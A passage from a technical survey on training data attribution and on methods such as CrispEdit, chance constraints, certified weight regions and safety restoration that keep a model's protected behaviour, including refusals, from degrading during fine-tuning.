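The AdamW formula did better in every row, but each formula works only for its own optimizer. When the small network trained with SGD instead, at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047.

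The fall in accuracy at higher learning rates is more worrying because the runs were so short. The reported data and batch sizes imply 78 steps for the MNIST run, 48 for the GPT-2 runs in the table, and 64 for the Llama run. The best scores may also come from models that had learned very little. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ a weight in the MNIST network could move by only about 0.0008 over the whole run.

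Errors also grew with the number of steps remaining after the removal. For examples removed near the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. In the GPT-2 experiments with text blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the data, and so the number of steps, cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-5}$, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

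### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error itself. Let $\delta_t$ again be the perturbation that the formula predicts at step $t$. The true AdamW update differs from its linear approximation by a remainder whose size for weight $i$ is roughly

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{v_i}}\,\|\delta_t\|^2+\frac{\eta_t}{v_i}\,(H_t\delta_t)_i^2 ,$$

where $v_i$ is AdamW's running average of that weight's squared gradient. The first term comes from the third derivative of the loss, and the second from the way AdamW squares gradients. Both grow with the square of the perturbation, as the remainder did for a single projected step.

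Adding up these remainders over the later steps gives an error estimate for each example and requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step. Over 4,992 MNIST examples, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it is useful for identifying the least reliable scores. It doesn't bound the error, because the formula omits constants. The sum also leaves out how later steps amplify or shrink earlier errors, and the one-weight case shows that the amplification can be large.

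Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, but their experiments don't separate it from other sources of error. To save computation, their method replaces each Hessian with an average of products $gg^\top$ of the examples' gradients. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't represent the negative curvature that multiplied the perturbation by 145. For the language models, they also followed only a few hundred randomly chosen weights at a time and averaged the results over ten such choices. Some of the error must come from these shortcuts. In small networks that classify digits, Hong and colleagues found that the classical formula consistently gave better scores when the Hessian was approximated more accurately.

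### How far ahead to look when choosing data

When choosing training data, predicting an example's effect a few steps ahead can work better than predicting it over the whole run. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its predicted effect on validation loss $K$ steps later, then trained on the best-scoring half of every batch of 64 MNIST images. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later effects, but the prediction also accumulates more error. Of the values they tried (2, 5, 10 and 25), the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$, and 25 at $10^{-4}$.

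The best horizon at the lowest learning rate was also the largest tested, so an even longer one might have done better. But reducing the learning rate tenfold, from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$, only doubled the useful horizon.

Choosing data this way during training matched or beat scoring every candidate after a complete run and then retraining. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.2-1B on half of the Tulu3 candidates gave a test perplexity (lower is better) of 1.886 with short-horizon scores and 1.957 with whole-run scores.

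### Computing the derivative exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these shortcuts by computing the exact derivative through the whole training run. They give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. The query's loss after training is then a function $f(w)$. Starting from the final model, their algorithm works back through every step, including the optimizer's internal state, to find the slope of $f$ with respect to each $w_i$. For a set $S$ of removed examples, the predicted change is

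$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\quad\text{with every } w_i=1 .$$

The prediction is still first-order, but it uses an exact derivative, provided that the training procedure is smooth enough for that derivative to be useful. Ilyas and Engstrom also ask a narrower question than usual. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, then ask how this particular model would have differed if its training data had been different.

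After a random 1% of the training data was removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA, where existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because $f$ is not linear in the weights of the examples. This happens even with the model that learns an average, where removing 1% of the numbers moves the average 1.01 times as far as the formula predicts, and removing 20% moves it 1.25 times as far.

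The method's main drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces this by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of queries. Since differentiation is linear, one pass gives the scores for a whole combination, and a few well-chosen combinations are enough to approximate the scores for many individual queries.

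### Which training runs keep the scores valid

Even an exact derivative can be useless over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that combined operations in an order absent from training. They ran MAGIC back through all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million weights. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. A derivative that started near 1 and grew at that rate would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps.

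Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass removed the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. In two runs, their rank correlations with the results of retraining were 0.217 and 0.168, which is close to chance for the 12 removals in each test.

Lee and colleagues then started from saved checkpoints and scored only the data used in a short window of further training. The table gives the correlations for the 86-million-weight model after removing 1% of the data. The number of steps in the fifth row is based on the assumption that training in that window used the same amount of data as in the windows in the first and third rows.

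| Steps in the window | Sequences per step | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

They decline to say whether the number of steps or the batch size matters more, because the two changed together. But in this table, every shorter window did better than every longer one, whatever the batch size, so the number of steps looks more important. Batch size may matter as well. With 512 sequences per step, 100-step windows on a model with 152 million weights had median correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest came from the window in which the model was just beginning to solve the test problems.

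These windows used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, higher than any in Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. Yet their approximate scores had a correlation of only 0.327 in a 96-step run. The tests differ, since one removed a single example from a single step and the other removed 1% of the data, but the contrast suggests that an exact derivative can avoid much of the error over 100 steps. Over several hundred steps, the exact derivative no longer helped.

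The results also depended on the optimizer and its damping. Short windows gave infinite scores when AdamW had no damping inside its square root. Adding a tiny amount ($10^{-6}$) gave a correlation of 0.96. Much stronger damping didn't help over the full run, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all. With Muon, an alternative to AdamW, the model learned well and a short window gave a correlation of 0.84.

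As a baseline, Lee and colleagues took the inner product of each training gradient with the test gradient at the start of the window, ignoring the effects of later steps. This baseline's correlation with the results of retraining was between −0.08 and 0.21. Guo and colleagues used a score similar to this inner product to pick low-conflict examples, so it is unsurprising that those examples did so much damage.

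### When near-zero scores miss the effect of a whole group

The scores apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer but kept the same data, the rankings of individual text blocks had correlations of at most 0.09. *Small edits, large models* (2026) uses MAGIC to trace a model's values to particular documents. Each of its ten fine-tuning runs passed its own retraining check with a correlation of 1.00, but an earlier pilot had shown that scores from one run can contain noise that such a check doesn't detect.

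Adding up scores for a group of examples can be even more misleading. Worked arithmetic solutions made up 12.5% of the data in the 152-million-weight model's windows. They were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their scores largely cancelled and the average was close to zero. Based on the sum of the scores, deleting all the worked solutions should change little. But when Lee and colleagues deleted them and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks instead.

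This change was far larger than any on which the scores had passed a test, and the worked solutions were also the only training data in the same format as the test. However, a developer who wants to use the scores to rule out an effect from a whole dataset would be extrapolating in the same way. If only 1% removals have been checked, a near-zero total score for a large group is weak evidence that removing the group would have little effect.

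At the scale of pretraining, people still need rougher approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them by training GPT-2-style models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain that fact or pattern. The paper also cites an earlier study of larger models, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

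### One model, or all the models that training could produce

MAGIC predicts how removing a training example would change one model trained with a fixed random seed. A developer who plans to retrain usually can't keep everything else the same, so they need to know how the removal would affect models in general. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

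Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models only slightly, while two runs on identical data may differ a great deal. The change seen after a single retraining run is then mostly due to chance, so the poor correlations found in earlier tests of influence functions don't prove that the formula is wrong. Testing it would require many runs with and without the example.

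Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that the unrolled response approaches the classical formula after long enough training, without assuming that the loss is convex. The unrolled response may also include movement along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat, but this made little difference to the outputs in their experiments. The theorem covers plain SGD with a learning rate that decays in a particular way, and it holds only if the run settles at a minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction reached about 90% late in training.

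The theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions partway through training. According to *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026), the error in an unrolled derivative can grow at first as the number of steps increases, even when the weights steadily approach their final values.

The distribution of results across training runs can also change while its average stays the same. In one regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing a data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. The same could happen with refusals. Suppose that without some example, every training run produces a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests. With the example, 19 runs in 20 produce a model that refuses all of them, and one produces a model that refuses none. The average is 95% either way, so the example's average influence is zero, even though it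 causes some runs to produce a model that never refuses.

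## What a guarantee for a whole training run would need

An exact null space protects a fixed set of inputs for any number of steps, but the null spaces used in practice are approximate, and most other guarantees cover only one small step. A guarantee for a whole run has to limit the damage from finite steps, track the sensitive directions as they change, and hold when training uses small batches of data. It should also extend to behaviour outside the reference examples. Each existing method meets only some of these requirements.

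### A budget for finite steps

With a projection refreshed at every step, the one-step remainders add up to at most $\beta T\ell^2/2$, where $\beta$ caps the curvature of the protected loss. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and training takes 1,000 steps of length 0.01. The protected loss can then rise by at most

$$\tfrac12\times10\times1{,}000\times0.01^2=0.5 .$$

Covering the same distance in 10,000 steps of length 0.001 lowers the limit to 0.05 but requires refreshing the projection ten times as often. With a frozen projection, the limit on a straight path would be 500 for either step length, which is too large to be useful.

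If the protected loss is the average negative log-probability of some correct answers, a rise of 0.5 cuts their typical probability by 39%, and a rise of 0.05 cuts it by 5%. A developer who can accept a rise of only 0.05 could take 100 steps of length 0.01 before reaching that limit.

### Training can raise the curvature

The budget is only as reliable as the cap on curvature, and there is good reason not to assume a small cap. Along an axis with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, this distance grows and training should diverge. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, its *sharpness*, often climbs to about $2/\eta$ during training and then stays there. They called this the *edge of stability*. *Understanding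 Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reproduces the pattern in a very simple model, where sharpness rises to the threshold and oscillates around it while the loss keeps falling unevenly, with occasional spikes.

If the protected loss became equally sharp, a lower learning rate would not improve the budget. A step has length $\eta\|g\|$, where $g$ is the projected training gradient, so setting $\beta=2/\eta$ gives

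$$\frac12\cdot\frac2\eta\cdot T\,(\eta\|g\|)^2=T\eta\,\|g\|^2 ,$$

which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps only through their product. A curvature of 10 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.2. Cutting the rate to 0.02 shortens the steps from 0.01 to 0.001, but the curvature can then rise to 100, and 10,000 steps allow a loss increase of 0.5 again.

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights. Its developers trained it on four trillion tokens of web text and then on a smaller, curated mix. Sharpness dropped early on and then rose through both stages. The $2/\eta$ rule would predict this rise, because the learning rate was falling for most of that time. For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that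 of the Hessian after the optimizer's rescaling, and the threshold is higher, at $38/\eta$ with the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay.

Sharpness does not always rise during training. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if the level at which it would settle is above its starting value and the effective learning rate allows it to grow. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that sharpness computed on the full dataset can be misleading when training uses small batches. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps may also end before sharpness has risen much.

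### Measuring the curvature of the protected loss

All of this concerns the *training* loss, but the budget depends on the curvature of the protected loss. The two curvatures may well rise together, since both losses belong to the same network, but neither determines the other.

Kalra and colleagues measure something close to what the budget requires. They take an update direction $\Delta$ from one loss and find the smallest learning rate at which a step along it would raise a different loss. They double or halve the learning rate until they bracket this value, then narrow the bracket. The search takes little compute, typically five or six evaluations of the loss and no Hessian. They define *relative critical sharpness* as 2 divided by that learning rate.

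They applied this to OLMo-2 before fine-tuning it on a mixture of maths and its original web data. When the mixture was mostly maths, relative sharpness was about ten times as high for the web data as for the other tests, so even a small step would have damaged the original loss. The curves for the tests crossed when about 70% of the mixture was web data. After training on one billion tokens, the best balance between maths and general knowledge was at about 60%, so a measurement at the starting weights had predicted a good mixture for a fairly long run.

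As a budget for projected training, though, the measure breaks down. If $g_P$ and $H_P$ are the gradient and Hessian of the protected loss, the critical learning rate is approximately

$$\eta_c\approx\frac{2\,g_P^\top\Delta}{\Delta^\top H_P\,\Delta} .$$

A projected step has $g_P^\top\Delta=0$. If the protected loss has positive curvature along that step, any nonzero learning rate raises the loss, so $\eta_c$ is zero and the relative sharpness is infinite. Searching instead for the learning rate that raises the protected loss by a chosen tolerance would avoid this problem and take about as much compute.

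A measurement gives the curvature along one direction at one point, but the budget requires a limit on curvature that holds along the whole path. Repeating the search every few steps would catch a gradual rise in curvature but could miss a sudden one.

### CrispEdit: constraining the second-order term

Another approach is to avoid moving the weights in directions where the protected loss curves sharply. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) does this when editing facts in a model. It minimises the loss on the edits while limiting how much the model's behaviour can change on a reference dataset.

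The obvious way to measure that movement is the change in the reference loss. Its second-order expansion has a gradient term, which vanishes only at a minimum, and developers seldom train language models that far. CrispEdit therefore subtracts the linear part. For a reference example with answer $y$, original outputs $f_0$ and new outputs $f$, the *Bregman divergence* is

$$\ell(f,y)-\ell(f_0,y)-\nabla\ell(f_0,y)^\top(f-f_0) .$$

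This is zero when nothing has changed, and so is its gradient, whether or not the model was at a minimum. To second order it equals $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_{\text{out}}\,J\big]$$

is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.

For a language model with the standard loss, the answer $y$ cancels out of the divergence, which becomes the KL divergence from the original output distribution to the new one. $G$ is then the Fisher matrix. CrispEdit and SafeGrad therefore measure the same kind of drift, but CrispEdit blocks directions in advance, while SafeGrad corrects the model after it has drifted.

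The linear term remains in the loss even after it is subtracted from the measure. Suppose the probability of a correct answer falls from 50% to 49.3%. The divergence is about 0.0001, but the loss rises by 0.014, more than 100 times as much. This can't happen to first order in the exact null space of $G$, because the outputs don't change, but it can happen in the approximate null space that CrispEdit uses.

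CrispEdit builds that space by discarding the leading eigenvectors of $G$ until the discarded ones account for a chosen share of its total curvature, and it trains along the rest. The share was 70% in the main ZsRE experiment, so the permitted directions could still hold up to 30% of the curvature.

### Making the projector small enough

$G$ is far too large to store. The matrix that CrispEdit edits in each chosen layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 59 million weights, so its block of $G$ would have over three quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC), which replaces the block with a product of two small matrices:

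$$G\approx A\otimes S .$$

$A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the layer's inputs $a$, and $S$ is the same average for the gradients at the layer's outputs. Together they have about 222 million entries. The approximation ignores curvature shared between layers and treats the inputs and output gradients as independent.

Each eigenvalue of the product is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. The projector rotates the weight gradient into the two sets of eigenvectors, sets to zero every entry whose product is above a cut-off, and rotates the result back. Suppose the inputs have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and the outputs have eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The four products are 10, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.0001. With a cut-off of 0.05, training can change how the heavily used input direction affects the output direction that hardly matters, because that product is only 0.01. A projector like AlphaEdit's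 uses only the inputs, so it would block all changes along the heavily used input direction.

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's constraint is the more restrictive of the two when both edit one layer. If a weight change maps every reference input to zero, the layer's outputs stay the same, so the model's outputs do too, and the change must lie in the null space of $G$. (Their summary calls AlphaEdit's null space a *strict* subset, but the proof allows the two to be equal.)

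The extra restriction does have a benefit, however. A change in AlphaEdit's exact null space preserves the layer's outputs whatever its size, whereas the null space of $G$ protects them only near the current weights. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative on every reference example, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect and $G$ has no curvature in those directions, but a large change could switch the unit on. In practice, both methods use cut-offs to approximate their null spaces. The theorem covers only exact null spaces, so it doesn't show which approximation protects more.

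### Editing results, and curvature that goes stale

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edited models wrote free-form answers to each question, with and without a question-and-answer template, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CrispEdit-Seq makes the edits in rounds of 100, while plain CrispEdit trains on all 3,000 together.

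| Edits from | Method | With template | Without template | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
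| CounterFact | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 73.0 |

Both versions of CrispEdit preserved general abilities almost completely, and AlphaEdit clearly didn't. The methods were closer on the edits themselves. Without the template, AlphaEdit did better on two of the three datasets, and much better on WikiBigEdit. The comparison also doesn't test neighbouring facts, which can be damaged even when the MMLU score stays stable, as happened with BetaEdit.

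The language-model version of CrispEdit computes the reference curvature once, before any edits. CrispEdit-Seq adds statistics for each round of edits, which protects earlier edits, but it never recomputes the curvature for the reference data. In a small test, the team trained a network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. They recomputed the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, because they expected drift to make it inaccurate. They didn't compare the refreshed projector with a frozen one in either setting.

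In case (b) of the two-weight example, the protected loss has no curvature along $x$ at the start, so a second-order constraint computed there permits free movement in that direction. By $x=2$, the Gauss–Newton curvature along $x$ has grown to 16, but a stale projector does not account for it. The second-order constraint does no better here than a frozen first-order projection, since both describe only the starting point.

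A guarantee would need a limit on how fast the curvature itself changes. If the Hessian of the protected divergence changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$P(\theta_0+\Delta)\;\le\;\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+\frac M6\,\|\Delta\|^3 .$$

With $M=60$, the last term is at most 0.01 after a movement of 0.1 and 0.08 after a movement of 0.2. The cached curvature is therefore usable only within a limited range, and training should stop to recompute it before leaving that range. CrispEdit has no such stopping rule, and Ikram and colleagues leave trust-region methods, which limit the size of each move, to future work.

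Recomputing the protected directions during training may be practical. CrispEdit kept general abilities nearly as well with 100 reference examples as with many more, and 3,000 edits on ZsRE took about four minutes. Projecting after the optimizer's rescaling would also help. CrispEdit projects the gradient before Adam rescales it, and the rescaling can move the update back into protected directions.

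### A constraint that responds to drift

A projection keeps each new step from doing harm to first order, but it doesn't undo the small errors left by earlier steps. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a rule from control theory that accounts for the accumulated drift.

They begin with a set of safe answers. For each one, the *degradation* $u_i$ is the rise in its negative log-probability since the start of fine-tuning. Limiting the average would let a few severe failures hide among many unchanged answers, so they limit the *share* of answers whose degradation exceeds a threshold $\tau$ to at most $\alpha$. Counting isn't differentiable, so they replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller than it:

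$$g(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(1+b\,(u_i-\tau),\,0\big)-\alpha\;\le\;0 .$$

With the values in the main experiments ($\tau=0.1$, $b=10$, $\alpha=0.05$), the term for each answer simplifies to $\max(10u_i,0)$. The constraint then limits the average degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This implies that at most 5% of answers can degrade by more than 0.1. But it is still a limit on an average, and its gradient gives every degraded answer the same weight, however large the degradation.

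To enforce the limit, they require the weights to move so that

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\;\le\;-\kappa\,g .$$

While $g$ is negative, it may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it becomes positive, it has to fall. At each step the method uses the ordinary fine-tuning direction if it satisfies this condition. Otherwise the method subtracts just enough of $\nabla g$ to satisfy it, which gives the closest direction that does.

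### Does the condition survive real training?

In continuous time, $g$ can never cross zero if it starts below it. Entesari and Fazlyab say that the guarantee needs exact values of $g$ and its gradient. Even exact values aren't enough once the steps are finite, though. Let $C$ cap the curvature of $g$. A step of length $\ell$ at learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$g_{\text{new}}\;\le\;(1-\eta\kappa)\,g_{\text{old}}+\frac C2\,\ell^2 .$$

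They set $\kappa=1/\eta$, which removes the first term. A single step may then use all the room left under the limit, and curvature can push it over.

For example, suppose $g=x^2-1$ and training pushes $x$ upward from 0.9. The rule permits a step of 0.106, which takes $x$ to 1.006, slightly past the limit of 1. The next step brings $x$ back to 1.00002. Halving $\kappa$ would permit a first step of only 0.053, and $x$ would approach 1 without crossing it.

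The overshoot is small and doesn't build up. With $C=10$ and steps of 0.01, $g$ exceeds its limit by at most 0.0005 after any step, whether the run has ten steps or 10,000. The refreshed projection, by contrast, allowed an increase of 0.5 over 1,000 such steps. Feedback is therefore the most promising idea here for long runs.

Several details of the actual method stand between it and that bound:

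- The ramp has a corner where $u_i=0$ at these settings, and every answer starts exactly there. No finite $C$ covers a corner.
- The method estimates $g$ from ten safety examples at a time. If 10% of all the answers were over the threshold, twice the permitted share, 35% of batches would contain none of them. The paper suggests adding a safety margin to the estimate, which would help without giving a proof.
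- The optimizer is AdamW. It rescales the corrected direction, so the step may no longer satisfy the condition, and the choice $\kappa=1/\eta$ loses its meaning.

A smoother function could remove the corner. The paper also discusses an exponential, $e^{b(u_i-\tau)}$, but with $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the original model would satisfy that constraint only if $b$ were at least 30.

### What the constraint achieved

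Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models for 2,000 steps, which was 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table gives the harmful score and then the accuracy on school maths problems, both in percent. "Before" is the model after safety training but before fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 49.5 / 54.2 | 34.8 / 13.8 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
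| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 82.4 / 35.8 | 79.6 / 20.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The constraint kept harmfulness close to its starting level in all three models, even with this much harmful data. It also restricted learning less than AsFT did. On the smallest model, however, accuracy was less than half of what plain fine-tuning reached.

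A constraint measured against a reference model can preserve only the safety that the reference has, and the starting level here was also poor. Safety training had *raised* the harmful score from 43.4% to 54.6% in the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama.

It is also unclear how much the particular limit matters. In a test of different settings on the smallest model, the starting model already violated some versions of the constraint by a wide margin. With $b=1$, each unchanged answer counts as 0.9 against a limit of 0.05, so the rule keeps pushing the model to make the safe answers more likely. That version had a harmful score of 30.3%, compared with 32.0% at the usual settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from regular training on safe answers, as in SafeInstr, with the correction controlling how strongly it is applied.

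### Certified regions of weight space

Every approach so far depends on knowing something about the path that training takes. Another option is to find a region of weight space in which *every* model meets the requirement, and then confine training to that region. The guarantee then holds for any learning rate, optimizer or number of steps.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, where the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. After each update, any weight outside its limits is moved back to the nearest limit. When a model is trained on several tasks in sequence, the weights stay inside the overlap of the tasks' boxes. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines allow planned updates to medical software only if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe, which a test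 after training can't do.

*Interval bound propagation* can certify a box by carrying a range of possible values through the network in place of a single number. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 1, the product lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the next weight has the same limits, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21. For a classifier, the worst case pairs the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

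The search for a large box alternates between widening the box's limits and penalising violations of the accuracy requirement. Because the search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, a final calculation certifies the true accuracy of the box it finds.

### How loose the bounds are

The bounds are valid but pessimistic, and they get looser as networks get deeper and wider. Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they come from the same source. Suppose a hidden value between 0.9 and 1.1 feeds two units that pass it on unchanged, and the output is their difference. The true difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

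Width makes the problem worse because a box allows every weight to reach its worst-case limit at once. If a unit has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each weight can move by 0.001, the unit's output can move by up to 4.1. If each weight moved by 0.001 in a random direction, the output would typically move by only 0.064. Keeping the worst case below 0.1 would mean limiting each weight's movement to about 0.000024.

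A box is also a poor fit for a sensitive direction that involves several weights. If the protected output is $x+y$, the weights can move any distance along $(1,-1)$ without changing it. A box with equal sides that limits the change to 0.1 has to keep both weights within 0.05 of their starting values. The framework also allows more flexible shapes, but the experiments used boxes.

The experiments were therefore small. For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. For photographs, they certified only the classifier on top of a frozen network. For hate speech and sentiment, they took frozen text embeddings from models by OpenAI, Mistral and others and certified a single linear layer. With two classes and OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embeddings, that layer has about 6,000 weights. They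 say the method can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, but they did not certify a language model's weights in these experiments. They also expect the early layers of a deep network to become effectively frozen, because uncertainty in those layers spreads through all the later ones.

Even if every model in a box is safe, none of them may be useful. When the digit classifier had to learn a second pair of digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on them. Accuracy rose to about 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using a small sample of the second task to choose which ones could change. They also found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, while later ones were larger mainly in directions that didn't help. InterContiNet, an interval method from 2022, had even more trouble. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, its intervals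 tended to collapse, and its published settings included learning rates from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$.

### Behaviour outside the reference data

Even a perfect certificate concerns particular examples. To extend it to new ones, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. For accuracy measured on $N$ independent examples, the margin at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}} ,$$

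which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000. To promise 90% accuracy from 1,000 examples, a box therefore has to guarantee 93.9% on them.

The margin is valid only if those examples were not used to train the model or choose the box. The published pseudocode uses the same task data for training and the search, so the final certificate would need a fresh sample. The new inputs must also come from the same distribution as the sample.

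For refusals, the last condition is the hardest to meet. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. The calculation gives no bound for prompts from someone searching for one the model won't refuse, because those prompts aren't drawn at random.

Every method in this section has a version of this problem. CrispEdit protects what its Wikipedia sample exercises, and the chance constraint protects 5,000 fixed answers. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses during training, which would follow the model's behaviour as it changes. This approach would still depend on the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the scoring model.

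### Testing, rollback and repair

When no proof covers the whole run, a developer can test the protected behaviour during training, save the weights regularly, and return to the last version that passed. This method needs no estimate of curvature and works with any optimizer, but it catches only failures that the tests can detect. Using the same prompts to choose among many saved versions also favours those that passed by luck, so the final version needs a test on new prompts.

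If going back would lose too much useful learning, the remaining option is to repair the finished model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* raises the loss on harmful text while trying to keep the loss on useful data from rising by more than 0.1. In its ideal form, the method takes the step that raises the harmful loss fastest within a limited distance, and measures distance by the curvature of the useful loss. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss, $H$ the Hessian of the useful loss, and $\delta$ the permitted distance. The solution is

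$$\Delta=\delta\;\frac{H^{-1}g_h}{\sqrt{g_h^\top H^{-1}g_h}} .$$

This resembles an influence function, which also multiplies a gradient by an inverse Hessian. The practical version keeps the direction $H^{-1}g_h$ but replaces the distance limit with a scaling factor that sets the step length. It also approximates $H^{-1}$ and mixes in curvature from some of the harmful data. The limit of 0.1 therefore becomes a target, and someone has to measure the loss after the repair to check whether it was met.

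The method assumes that fine-tuning leaves the geometry of harmful content largely intact. To support this, the paper compares maps of the loss before and after fine-tuning and finds a structural difference of 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. But each map uses 32 examples and covers only two directions in a model with billions of weights. The losses before and after fine-tuning are also highly correlated, but the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if fine-tuning made every harmful answer easier to produce by the same amount.

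The repair worked well on three models fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions and tested on 382 harmful prompts. After repair, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of the prompts, compared with 8.1% under SaLoRA, a defence that projects new features away from the original safety features during fine-tuning. The repaired Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful responses to 1.5%, and the repaired Llama 2 7B gave none. With 382 prompts, a result of zero is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to 0.8% on similar prompts.
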